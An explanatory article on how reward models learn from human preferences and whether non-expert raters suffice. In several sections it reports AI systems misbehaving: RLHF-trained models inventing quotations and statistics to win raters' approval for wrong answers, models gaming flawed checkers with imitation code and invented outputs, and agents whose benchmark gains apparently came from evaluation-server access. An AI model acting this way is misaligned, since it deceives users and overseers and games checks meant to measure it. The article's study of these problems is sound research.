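# Expert-level reward models and how to source expert preference data for training AI

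## How reward models learn from human judgements, and where expertise matters

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict text. This gives it broad knowledge but does not make it answer questions well consistently. Developers train it to do that in a later stage called post-training, much of which relies on a reward model, a second model that scores the first model's answers. Developers use these scores to train the language model to produce better-scoring answers more often.

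A reward model's scores come directly or indirectly from human judgement. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the history. Researchers first used formulas that counted the words a generated text shared with a reference text, and models learned to produce clumsy sentences that scored well. In 2017, researchers began learning the score from people's choices in game playing and robotics. They applied the method to summaries in 2020, and OpenAI used it for a general assistant, InstructGPT, in 2022.

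Nearly anyone can judge some kinds of answers. Most readers can say which of two short poems they like better, for example. But with a forty-line proof or a suggested diagnosis, a reader without training in the field may be able to tell only that it is fluent and sounds confident. Experts trained to judge the substance are scarce and expensive, so developers have good reason to hope that non-experts will be good enough.

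### From a choice to a score

The process starts with a prompt and two answers to it. A rater reads both and picks one. Developers collect thousands of these choices, which make up the preference data, and fit the reward model so that its scores reproduce them. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

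Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a rater picks A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

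The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers that scored best. This repeats over many thousands of prompts, and humans never read most of the answers.

The case for comparisons, as Lambert argues in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, part of a course on post-training, is that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. This is plausible for poems and summaries but much less obvious for proofs, and the formula doesn't correct for raters who choose wrongly. If 60% of raters prefer a persuasive wrong diagnosis to the right one, the best-fitting scores put the wrong diagnosis ahead by about 0.41, and another thousand votes from similar raters would only make that estimate more precise.

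### Other ways to record a judgement

Raters can also score each answer separately or write down their reasons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared these formats on the same material. Annotators scored two answers on five-point scales, then said which was better and by how much, then explained why. The comparisons captured distinctions that the scores missed, since annotators still leaned consistently towards one answer in 45.5% of cases where the two had equal helpfulness scores. But reward models trained on the two formats performed similarly. One fitted to the helpfulness scores got 93.0% on RewardBench, a public test of picking the better of two answers. The best one fitted to comparisons from scratch got 92.7%, and a combination got 94.1%. A model trained to write out the annotators' reasons before its verdict got 88.1%, slightly worse than the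 same design without the reasons. These were general-purpose annotators, however, and an expert's reasons may contain facts that theirs did not.

The same dataset is a good place to meet kappa, the usual measure of inter-rater agreement. Raw agreement flatters raters, since two people tossing coins will agree half the time. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce and divides by the most that was left to achieve:

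kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who agree on 80% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. Wang and colleagues used a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Their raw comparisons had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and dropping pairs where even those lay far apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. That makes for tidier training data, but kappa measures consistency and not truth, and the contested pairs that went out may include the ones where knowledge mattered most. (Physicians disagree with one another too, so a low kappa doesn't prove that raters are ignorant.)

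Reward models vary as much as the feedback. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, distinguish models that output only a number from generative ones, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. Other methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data. Some reward models score the outcome, while others score each step of the reasoning. This difference matters because a solution can reach the right answer by an invalid route, a problem proof graders face constantly.

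Much recent work uses rubrics, lists of checkable criteria with weights. A grader, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use the scoring rule of HealthBench, a medical benchmark:

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall" items, the last being common mistakes. A small rubric for a question about a sudden, severe headache might look like this:

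- Essential, +5: tells the person to seek emergency care.
- Important, +3: names warning signs such as confusion or a stiff neck.
- Pitfall, −4: recommends aspirin, which is dangerous if the cause is bleeding.

An answer that meets both positive criteria and avoids the pitfall scores 8/8, or 1. One that urges emergency care but also suggests aspirin scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. The scores depend on the formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that gives credit for each pitfall avoided and divides by the total of all weights, ignoring signs. Under that rule the aspirin answer gets 5/12, or 0.42, and a blank answer gets 4/12, or 0.33, because it avoids the pitfall.

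Rubrics shift the need for expertise from judging responses to writing the criteria. Writing the third line required knowing about aspirin and bleeding, but checking for the word "aspirin" takes no medical training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points to recent technical reports as a sign that rubrics now matter in large-scale training. Rubrics are useful even where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning steps that checking only the final answer would miss.

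### Three things that "can judge" may mean

A claim that a reward model can judge proofs or diagnoses may mean that it ranks answers well, detects errors, or stays accurate while another model is trained on its scores. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

Ranking means agreeing with experts about which of two answers is better. RewardBench measures this ability, which is probably the easiest to achieve because two answers often differ in ways unrelated to the hard part of the question. For example, one may be unfinished or ignore half of what the user asked.

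Detecting errors is harder than choosing the better of two answers. Two proofs can both be wrong, and a judge may correctly favour the better one without locating the gap in either. A judge can also err by accepting wrong solutions or by rejecting correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A specialised mathematics reward model, on different test sets, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A single accuracy figure would not show which kind of error each judge makes more often.

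Once a reward model is in use, its accuracy during training matters most, and a fixed test cannot measure this because the answers change in response to the score. Lambert calls a reward model's benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

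### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation in post-training is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers levels off and then falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human. Its scores counted as the truth, or "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For best-of-n the gold reward followed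 a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The variable d measures how far the language model's answers have moved from where they started (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance). The constant α reflects how useful the reward model is as a guide at first, and β how quickly it becomes misleading. Gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting level by d = α/β, even though the reward model's own score is still rising. Training the reward model on more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

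Additional comparisons bring diminishing returns, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The paper proves that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted distance from the starting model. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fit the law closely. If M is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

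The law holds for perfect labels and for noisy ones that follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which raters make more mistakes when two answers are close but still favour the better one on average. The theorem doesn't cover raters who consistently favour the worse answer, which matters to anyone relying on cheap raters.

### Random error and shared error

The distinction between slips and common mistakes is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 result that if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than any one of them and approaches certainty as the group grows.

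If three raters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven raters, the figure rises to 75%. But if a persuasive wrong answer leaves each lay rater right only 40% of the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. It is right 35.2% of the time with three raters and 25% with eleven.

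An average can hide this. Raters might be right 65% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the remaining, misleading fifth. Their overall accuracy would still be 60%, and a majority of three would be right 64.5% of the time, almost exactly as before. The difference would appear only with a large number of raters, when the majority's accuracy would approach 80% instead of 100% because it would get nearly every question in the misleading fifth wrong. The votes would give a developer little warning, since they would split about 65 to 35 for the right answer on the ordinary questions and about 60 to 40 for the wrong answer on the misleading ones.

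Lay errors are likely to cluster like this because non-experts judging a technical answer have little evidence beyond the answer itself, and the jury-theorem literature stresses that voters who rely on the same evidence are exposed to the same flaws in it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesises that readers take an assertive tone as a sign of truth and complex language as a sign that the writer is knowledgeable. Reward models can exaggerate these preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that they favour jargon and vague statements more than people do.

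Panels of AI judges can also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so heavily that the nine votes held about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with roughly 94% if the errors had been independent. Human annotators' errors overlapped less, giving 5.8 effective votes, but were still far from independent.

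The same split between random and systematic faults appears when researchers train models on a faulty reward. Random faults often do little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training in which the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, against 75.9% with clean rewards, although another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic faults in a perfect arithmetic checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the model was earning full marks for almost everything within about 50 steps and stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began writing imitation code with invented outputs, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with clean training. The checker's initial error rate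 did not predict which of these would happen.

Rubrics are open to the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader and examined the criteria that the grader newly marked as met. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Plesner and colleagues make the best case for worrying less about grader quality. They trained models on medical, legal and financial questions using a range of graders. Models trained with two of the cheap graders scored, on average, within one to three points of those trained with the best grader tested. Graders that agreed more closely with a reference judge did not reliably produce better models, although very weak graders could do real damage. The result is useful for controlling costs, but it concerns graders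 that check criteria somebody else has already written. The reference judges were also AI models, so the study would not have detected a blind spot they all shared.

### Sandwiching: testing non-experts where experts can check

Testing whether non-experts are good enough judges requires tasks that they cannot check but experts can. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops such a test from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, who called it sandwiching. The model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result only at the end. The measure of success is how close the non-experts came to what expert supervision would have achieved.

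In the researchers' first trial, participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialised subjects, with and without a chatbot to consult. Participants and the chatbot each got 57% right on their own. Together they got 75%, and 78% when the researchers pooled their answers, still well below the published estimate of 90% for experts.

The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. When their pooled answer had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time, and Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims because the model made them sound plausible. The trial was also easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question. The analysis left out one person who scored 84% unaided. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to harder material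 by having non-experts direct a model that writes software they could not review themselves.

Bowman and colleagues did not train anything on their participants' answers, and that training is the step that matters for reward models. A reward model starts as a language model already trained on textbooks, journals and worked solutions. Does the knowledge it gained from them make up for knowledge the raters lack?

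A reward model trained on lay raters' choices might still learn to score answers by correctness. If the raters' mistakes are scattered, the simplest pattern in their choices may be that correct answers tend to win, and a model that can already recognise correctness would need little training to start scoring by it. Some researchers go further and try labels produced without people. But the model could instead learn that answers win when they convince a non-expert. That pattern fits lay choices at least as well, since raters choose the answers that convince them, and a more knowledgeable model might just become better at predicting their mistakes. The two patterns agree on most pairs of answers, so the labels on those pairs can't be used to tell which one the model has learned. They differ only where the convincing answer is wrong, and those pairs need labels from a person or system that can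 recognise the error.

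## An experiment on raters misled by trained models, and its failed replication

If raters choose the answers that convince them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may make a language model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICLR 2025, is the best-known test of this idea. It reported that people approved far more of the model's wrong answers after training than before. Three other researchers later read the code and found that the reward model had been scoring answers about stories without being given the stories.

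### The original experiment

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. The first was QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). They reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The reference answers came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

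For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The other was trained on 8,525 human judgements of arguments about this kind of question. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. They based this rule on a pilot in which raters checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule matched the raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the raters matched one another (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

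People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each judgment and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They had the skills for the job but were short of time, since reading 4,000 words takes most people about 15 minutes.

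| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the Arena-based reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to figures reproduced in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small flaws in a reward can change a model's behaviour. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up giving the wrong yes-or-no verdict 58.5% of the time, more often than the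 50% expected from random guessing.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters or a lack of effort could explain the higher average error. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained. Raters also kept trying. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

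The trained models argued better for wrong answers. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the arguments were often inconsistent. One argument began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the model stuck to its choice. On a question about open-access journals, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading it and relied on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before this training passed 58.3%, and its error was easy to find.

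Another run used the gold labels as the reward. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less. This suggests that the problem was the quality of the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to extend the experiment, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Looking for the reason, they found two problems in the reading task.

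During training, both reward models scored arguments without the story, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. The language model did receive the story, but the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text contained enough to settle each question, it answered no for about 86 to 88% of them. Since the language model usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise one, training could improve almost nothing except the quality of the argument.

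They then repeated the Arena-based version with the full story available to both models. Llama 2 could not take in such long texts, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the language model reason before answering, and changed the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. They no longer saw reward hacking, by which they mean the training reward rising while correctness falls.

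Chandna and colleagues also ran the new model and prompts with the missing text left out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story clearly accounts for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking did not return. This result does not support their claim that the missing text alone caused the original hacking, because the newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference. Their definition of hacking is also narrow. Accuracy that starts near 50% on a two-way choice has little room to fall, and a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed near chance would not count as hacking.

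Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the original study's three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would find the corrected model's remaining wrong answers more convincing. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, a lot for an academic budget. In the programming task, they found that the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they did not retrain any models on this task to check.

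Wen and colleagues have replied that the flaws were part of the design. They argue that real raters cannot check a long document for every answer, so a reward model without the document fairly imitates hurried raters, and that many training systems shorten their inputs. The first point has some force, but a hurried rater can still search a passage for a name or a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The original paper also presented its set-up as standard and did not discuss the missing text. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, so a careful reader would have learned little from it.

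### What survives

The critique gives no reason to doubt that people approved 70.2% of the wrong answers after the model was trained, up from 46.7% before. It does change the explanation for the increase. The model had learned to satisfy a reward model that could not see the passage, which is a much more severe handicap than the ordinary weaknesses of Arena voters. Still, the arguments it learned also worked on the human raters, who had the passage and could have checked the answers given more time.

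The programming result is more reliable because the reward wasn't missing an essential document. The reward checked only whether a program passed two easy tests, which is a weak check but one people actually use. Training against it added 18 percentage points to the share of wrong programs that experienced programmers approved. The size of that effect is somewhat uncertain because the inputs were shortened.

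Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how far standard training makes models misleading. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones by reading a model's working at different stages of post-training. One test used wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that a rater had accepted when shown the answer alone. For one model, Tulu 3.1, reading the working exposed 71.7% of these errors before the model was trained on preference data and 60.2% afterwards. Selection may explain part of the drop, because an improved model's remaining errors are on harder questions. The raters were also AI models, although the researchers chose configurations that agreed moderately well with 19 undergraduates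 (a kappa of about 0.5). The working did not help the students themselves on a set of harder problems, where they judged 83.6% of answers correctly without it and 80.9% with it.

A much larger study found the same trade-off when developers set out to make models persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Because some of these models were trained to persuade, the result can't show that persuasion arises by accident, but it does show that rewarding a model for changing minds doesn't by itself make the model accurate.

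### Which judge a layperson resembles

In the first version of the reading experiment, the judge lacks the evidence and rewards a good argument for either answer. In the second, the judge is a general-purpose reward model that has the evidence, and it pushes the language model towards the correct answer.

A layperson can inspect every line of a proof, like a judge who has the story, but may not know what to check. Suppose line 12 applies a theorem that holds only for finite sets, and the set in question is infinite. A reader who has never met the theorem doesn't know there is a condition to check, so the error might as well be in a part of the story that the code cut off. Mistakes in a diagnosis are even harder for a layperson to find, because much of the information that would expose them was never on the page, such as which other illnesses produce the same symptoms and how common they are.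 Lay readers can catch some errors in both proofs and diagnoses, such as a wrong sum or an answer that contradicts the patient's stated age. For errors that take training to see, they are much closer to the judge without the story.

The corrected run is good evidence that training on lay votes need not stop a reward model from using what it can already understand. The Arena votes came from ordinary users asking about other things, yet the reward model favoured right answers once it was given the story. It presumably relied on its own reading ability, and the new prompt also instructed it to decide whether the answer was correct. The result would carry over to proofs only if the underlying model could follow the proof. Reading comprehension is a relatively easy test, and even so, 28% of the trained model's answers were wrong.

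### Experts and non-experts judging the same outputs

Wen and colleagues list the lack of raters with different levels of ability as a limitation of their study. Several recent studies had experts and non-experts judge the same AI outputs, but they did not train a reward model on the two sets of judgements.

The clearest split between expert and lay judges comes from fiction. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had writers from leading postgraduate programmes and AI models imitate 50 acclaimed authors. They then showed pairs of excerpts to 28 such writers and 131 lay judges. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the experts preferred the human text 82.7% of the time, whereas the lay judges tended to prefer the AI text. The lay judges talked mostly about flow and clarity, while the experts talked about voice, syntax and imagery. A companion study, *Readers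 Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), describes the general readers' choices as "a distinct preference pattern rather than mere noise". If so, collecting more lay votes would not remove the pattern. But fiction has no gold label, and the lay readers may simply have different taste. After the researchers trained the models on each author's complete works, the experts also preferred the AI text, 62% of the time.

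In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade the accuracy of an older model's medical answers, then showed a selection to 300 members of the public alongside answers from doctors. The participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers.

Experts also differ in how much experience they have. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) asked three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience to compare two answers to each of 70 questions about medication, one from ChatGPT 3.5 and one from a hospital's drug information service. All three preferred the hospital's answers overall and found factual errors more often in the chatbot's. One year in practice was enough to tell a weak chatbot from a specialist service, but the study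 had only one doctor at each level of experience, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

The study closest to the problem of convincing wrong answers is about emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked at whether a chatbot's reply endorsed the user's reading of events, for example by agreeing that a friend had acted out of malice. Such a reply can be warm and still entrench a mistaken belief. Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay raters judged the same replies. A majority vote of the lay raters caught only 18 of the 30 endorsements that both clinicians had marked, even though the form asked about endorsement directly. The chatbot endorsed users' readings more when told to act as a friend than as a therapist, yet lay raters found the two about equally helpful. Training a reward model on those helpfulness ratings would therefore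 have done little to favor the therapist's replies.

There were only thirty cases, and the clinicians often disagreed with each other about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40). Two AI judges using the same criteria agreed with the clinicians' average score more closely (kappas of 0.63 and 0.65) than the average lay score did (0.41). The AI judges seem to have had some of the knowledge that the lay raters lacked, at least after a clinical psychologist had helped write down what to look for.

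## Training a judge on easy problems or on no human labels

If the AI judges in the emotional-support study drew on knowledge from pretraining (the first stage of training, on text), developers may not need expert raters. Training would only have to get the model to use that knowledge when judging, which researchers call elicitation. Labels on easy problems might be enough to show the model which criteria to apply, and perhaps it could work them out with no labels at all.

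### Labels on easier problems

Easy-to-hard generalisation means training a model on problems that people can label reliably and using it on harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on science questions, trivia and arithmetic word problems. They gave Llama 2, an open model, a few solved examples and then tested it on hard questions only. In some runs the examples were easy, in others they were hard, and in a third set there were none. The measure was the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones also delivered:

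supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is accuracy on the hard questions. If a model gets 50% right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap.

The actual figure was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy examples can be the better choice because people label them more accurately. In one test, they gave better results than hard examples when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Error rates that high are plausible, since people who have PhDs or are studying for them can get up to 40% of very specialised physics questions wrong.

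The benefit shrank as the jump in difficulty grew. On university science questions, the share recovered was 74% with examples from eighth-grade tests and 57% with examples from third grade (ages eight and nine). The training sets often had only ten examples and never more than a few hundred. That few examples, even hard ones, could hardly teach a model much physics, so the experiment compared two ways of drawing out knowledge the model already had. It doesn't show whether easy labels could replace tens of thousands of expert ones.

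The ability to judge answers may carry over to harder problems better than the ability to write them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 and used them to score solutions at every level. In one test, a model with 34 billion parameters wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores picked the right answer on 52.5% of them. Plain majority voting among 256 solutions, from generators trained on the same three levels, reached at most 46.0%. The reward model's advantage over plain voting was larger on the hard problems, as the elicitation argument predicts.

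Reinforcement learning gave weaker support. A smaller model trained against a reward model that had learned from easy problems improved from 28.8% to 34.0% overall, slightly ahead of the best earlier model trained on all five levels (33.0%). Most of the gain was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more correct answers out of roughly 260. With a different training set, in which people had labelled each step, the gain on hard problems was 2.7 points. Sun and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by testing on 500 other problems from all five levels, so answers to hard problems had some influence on the result.

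Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that both studies were too optimistic, partly because they relied on human ideas of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues collected the results of thousands of models on six test sets and estimated each question's difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

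Here θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. The formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but it compares a model with a question. The researchers sorted each test set into ten bins by difficulty, trained models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains were mostly in neighbouring bins and shrank in more distant ones, where the trained model sometimes did worse than it had without the training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of specialised exam questions, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions but not with the harder half.

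The study tested models that answer questions, so it leaves open whether judges generalise better. The models had also already been post-trained for chat, which left less for training to draw out, and some bins held fewer than 80 questions. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, correlated only weakly with difficulty for models, which helps the case for easy labels. A set of problems that non-experts can label may therefore include many that models find hard, which could explain why human-easy examples worked so well for Hase and colleagues. But a judge also has to recognise the kinds of mistake it will meet in use, and some of those may occur only in expert work.

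### Labels from a weaker judge

Developers could instead have non-experts label the hard problems themselves and accept that some labels will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the fallible human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then compared this student with a copy of the large model trained on correct labels, which served as the ceiling:

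performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A student that merely copied its teacher would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest teacher, the median share recovered was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they disagreed with the teacher's labels.

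The method worked much less well for reward modelling. On the preference data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training the student to predict the text of the answers, without showing it which ones people preferred, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping the training at the best moment as well brought the total to 30–40%, but finding that moment requires the correct labels that the method is supposed to do without.

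Timing mattered because students began to copy their teachers' errors as training went on. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had seen all the data once. A reward model trained on lay choices could go wrong in the same way. With unlimited data and no countermeasures, a student should learn to copy its teacher exactly, so collecting more lay labels could make a reward model worse.

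Encouragingly, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when human raters supply the labels. Pretraining teaches language models to predict what people write, including their mistakes, but it hadn't taught these students to imitate small models.

Later work has recovered far more of the gap, at least with small models. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (April 2026), two researchers spent a week on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. A team of Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents had access to an evaluation server, and the gains vanished in production. Calculating how much of the gap was recovered requires gold labels, so the agents had guidance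 that would be unavailable in a field with no labelled data.

### Labels from the model itself

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that uses no teacher. ICM starts with a pretrained model and a list of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". It then looks for the set of true and false labels that fits together best according to the model's own predictions.

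The first ingredient is mutual predictability. ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

D is the whole labelled set, xᵢ is a claim, and yᵢ is its label. The sum is high when the labels all follow one concept that the model recognises, such as correct arithmetic, because the model can then easily guess each label from the rest. Unfortunately, the sum is also high when every label is "true".

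The second ingredient, logical consistency, rules that out. I(D) counts contradictions between labels. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, and A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The weight α usually starts at 50. At that setting, a contradiction lowers the score less than a drop in one label's probability from 90% to 86% does, so the search also has to repair contradictions directly.

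Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Consistency allows only one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Predictability favours the set that labels honesty and correct code as more harmless, because it matches the concept of harmlessness the model learned in pretraining.

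With 2,000 claims there are 2^2000 possible sets of labels, far too many to try, so ICM searches one step at a time:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks a claim, usually one logically related to those already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. It checks for contradictions. For each contradictory pair, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest U(D).
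4. It keeps the change if U(D) has gone up. If U(D) has gone down by some amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T).
5. It repeats from step 2, and may return to earlier labels and correct them.

T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. At the starting temperature of 10, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 points. After about 60 steps, the temperature is down to 2 and that chance is 8%. Accepting some bad changes early on keeps the search from getting stuck with a poor set of random starting labels.

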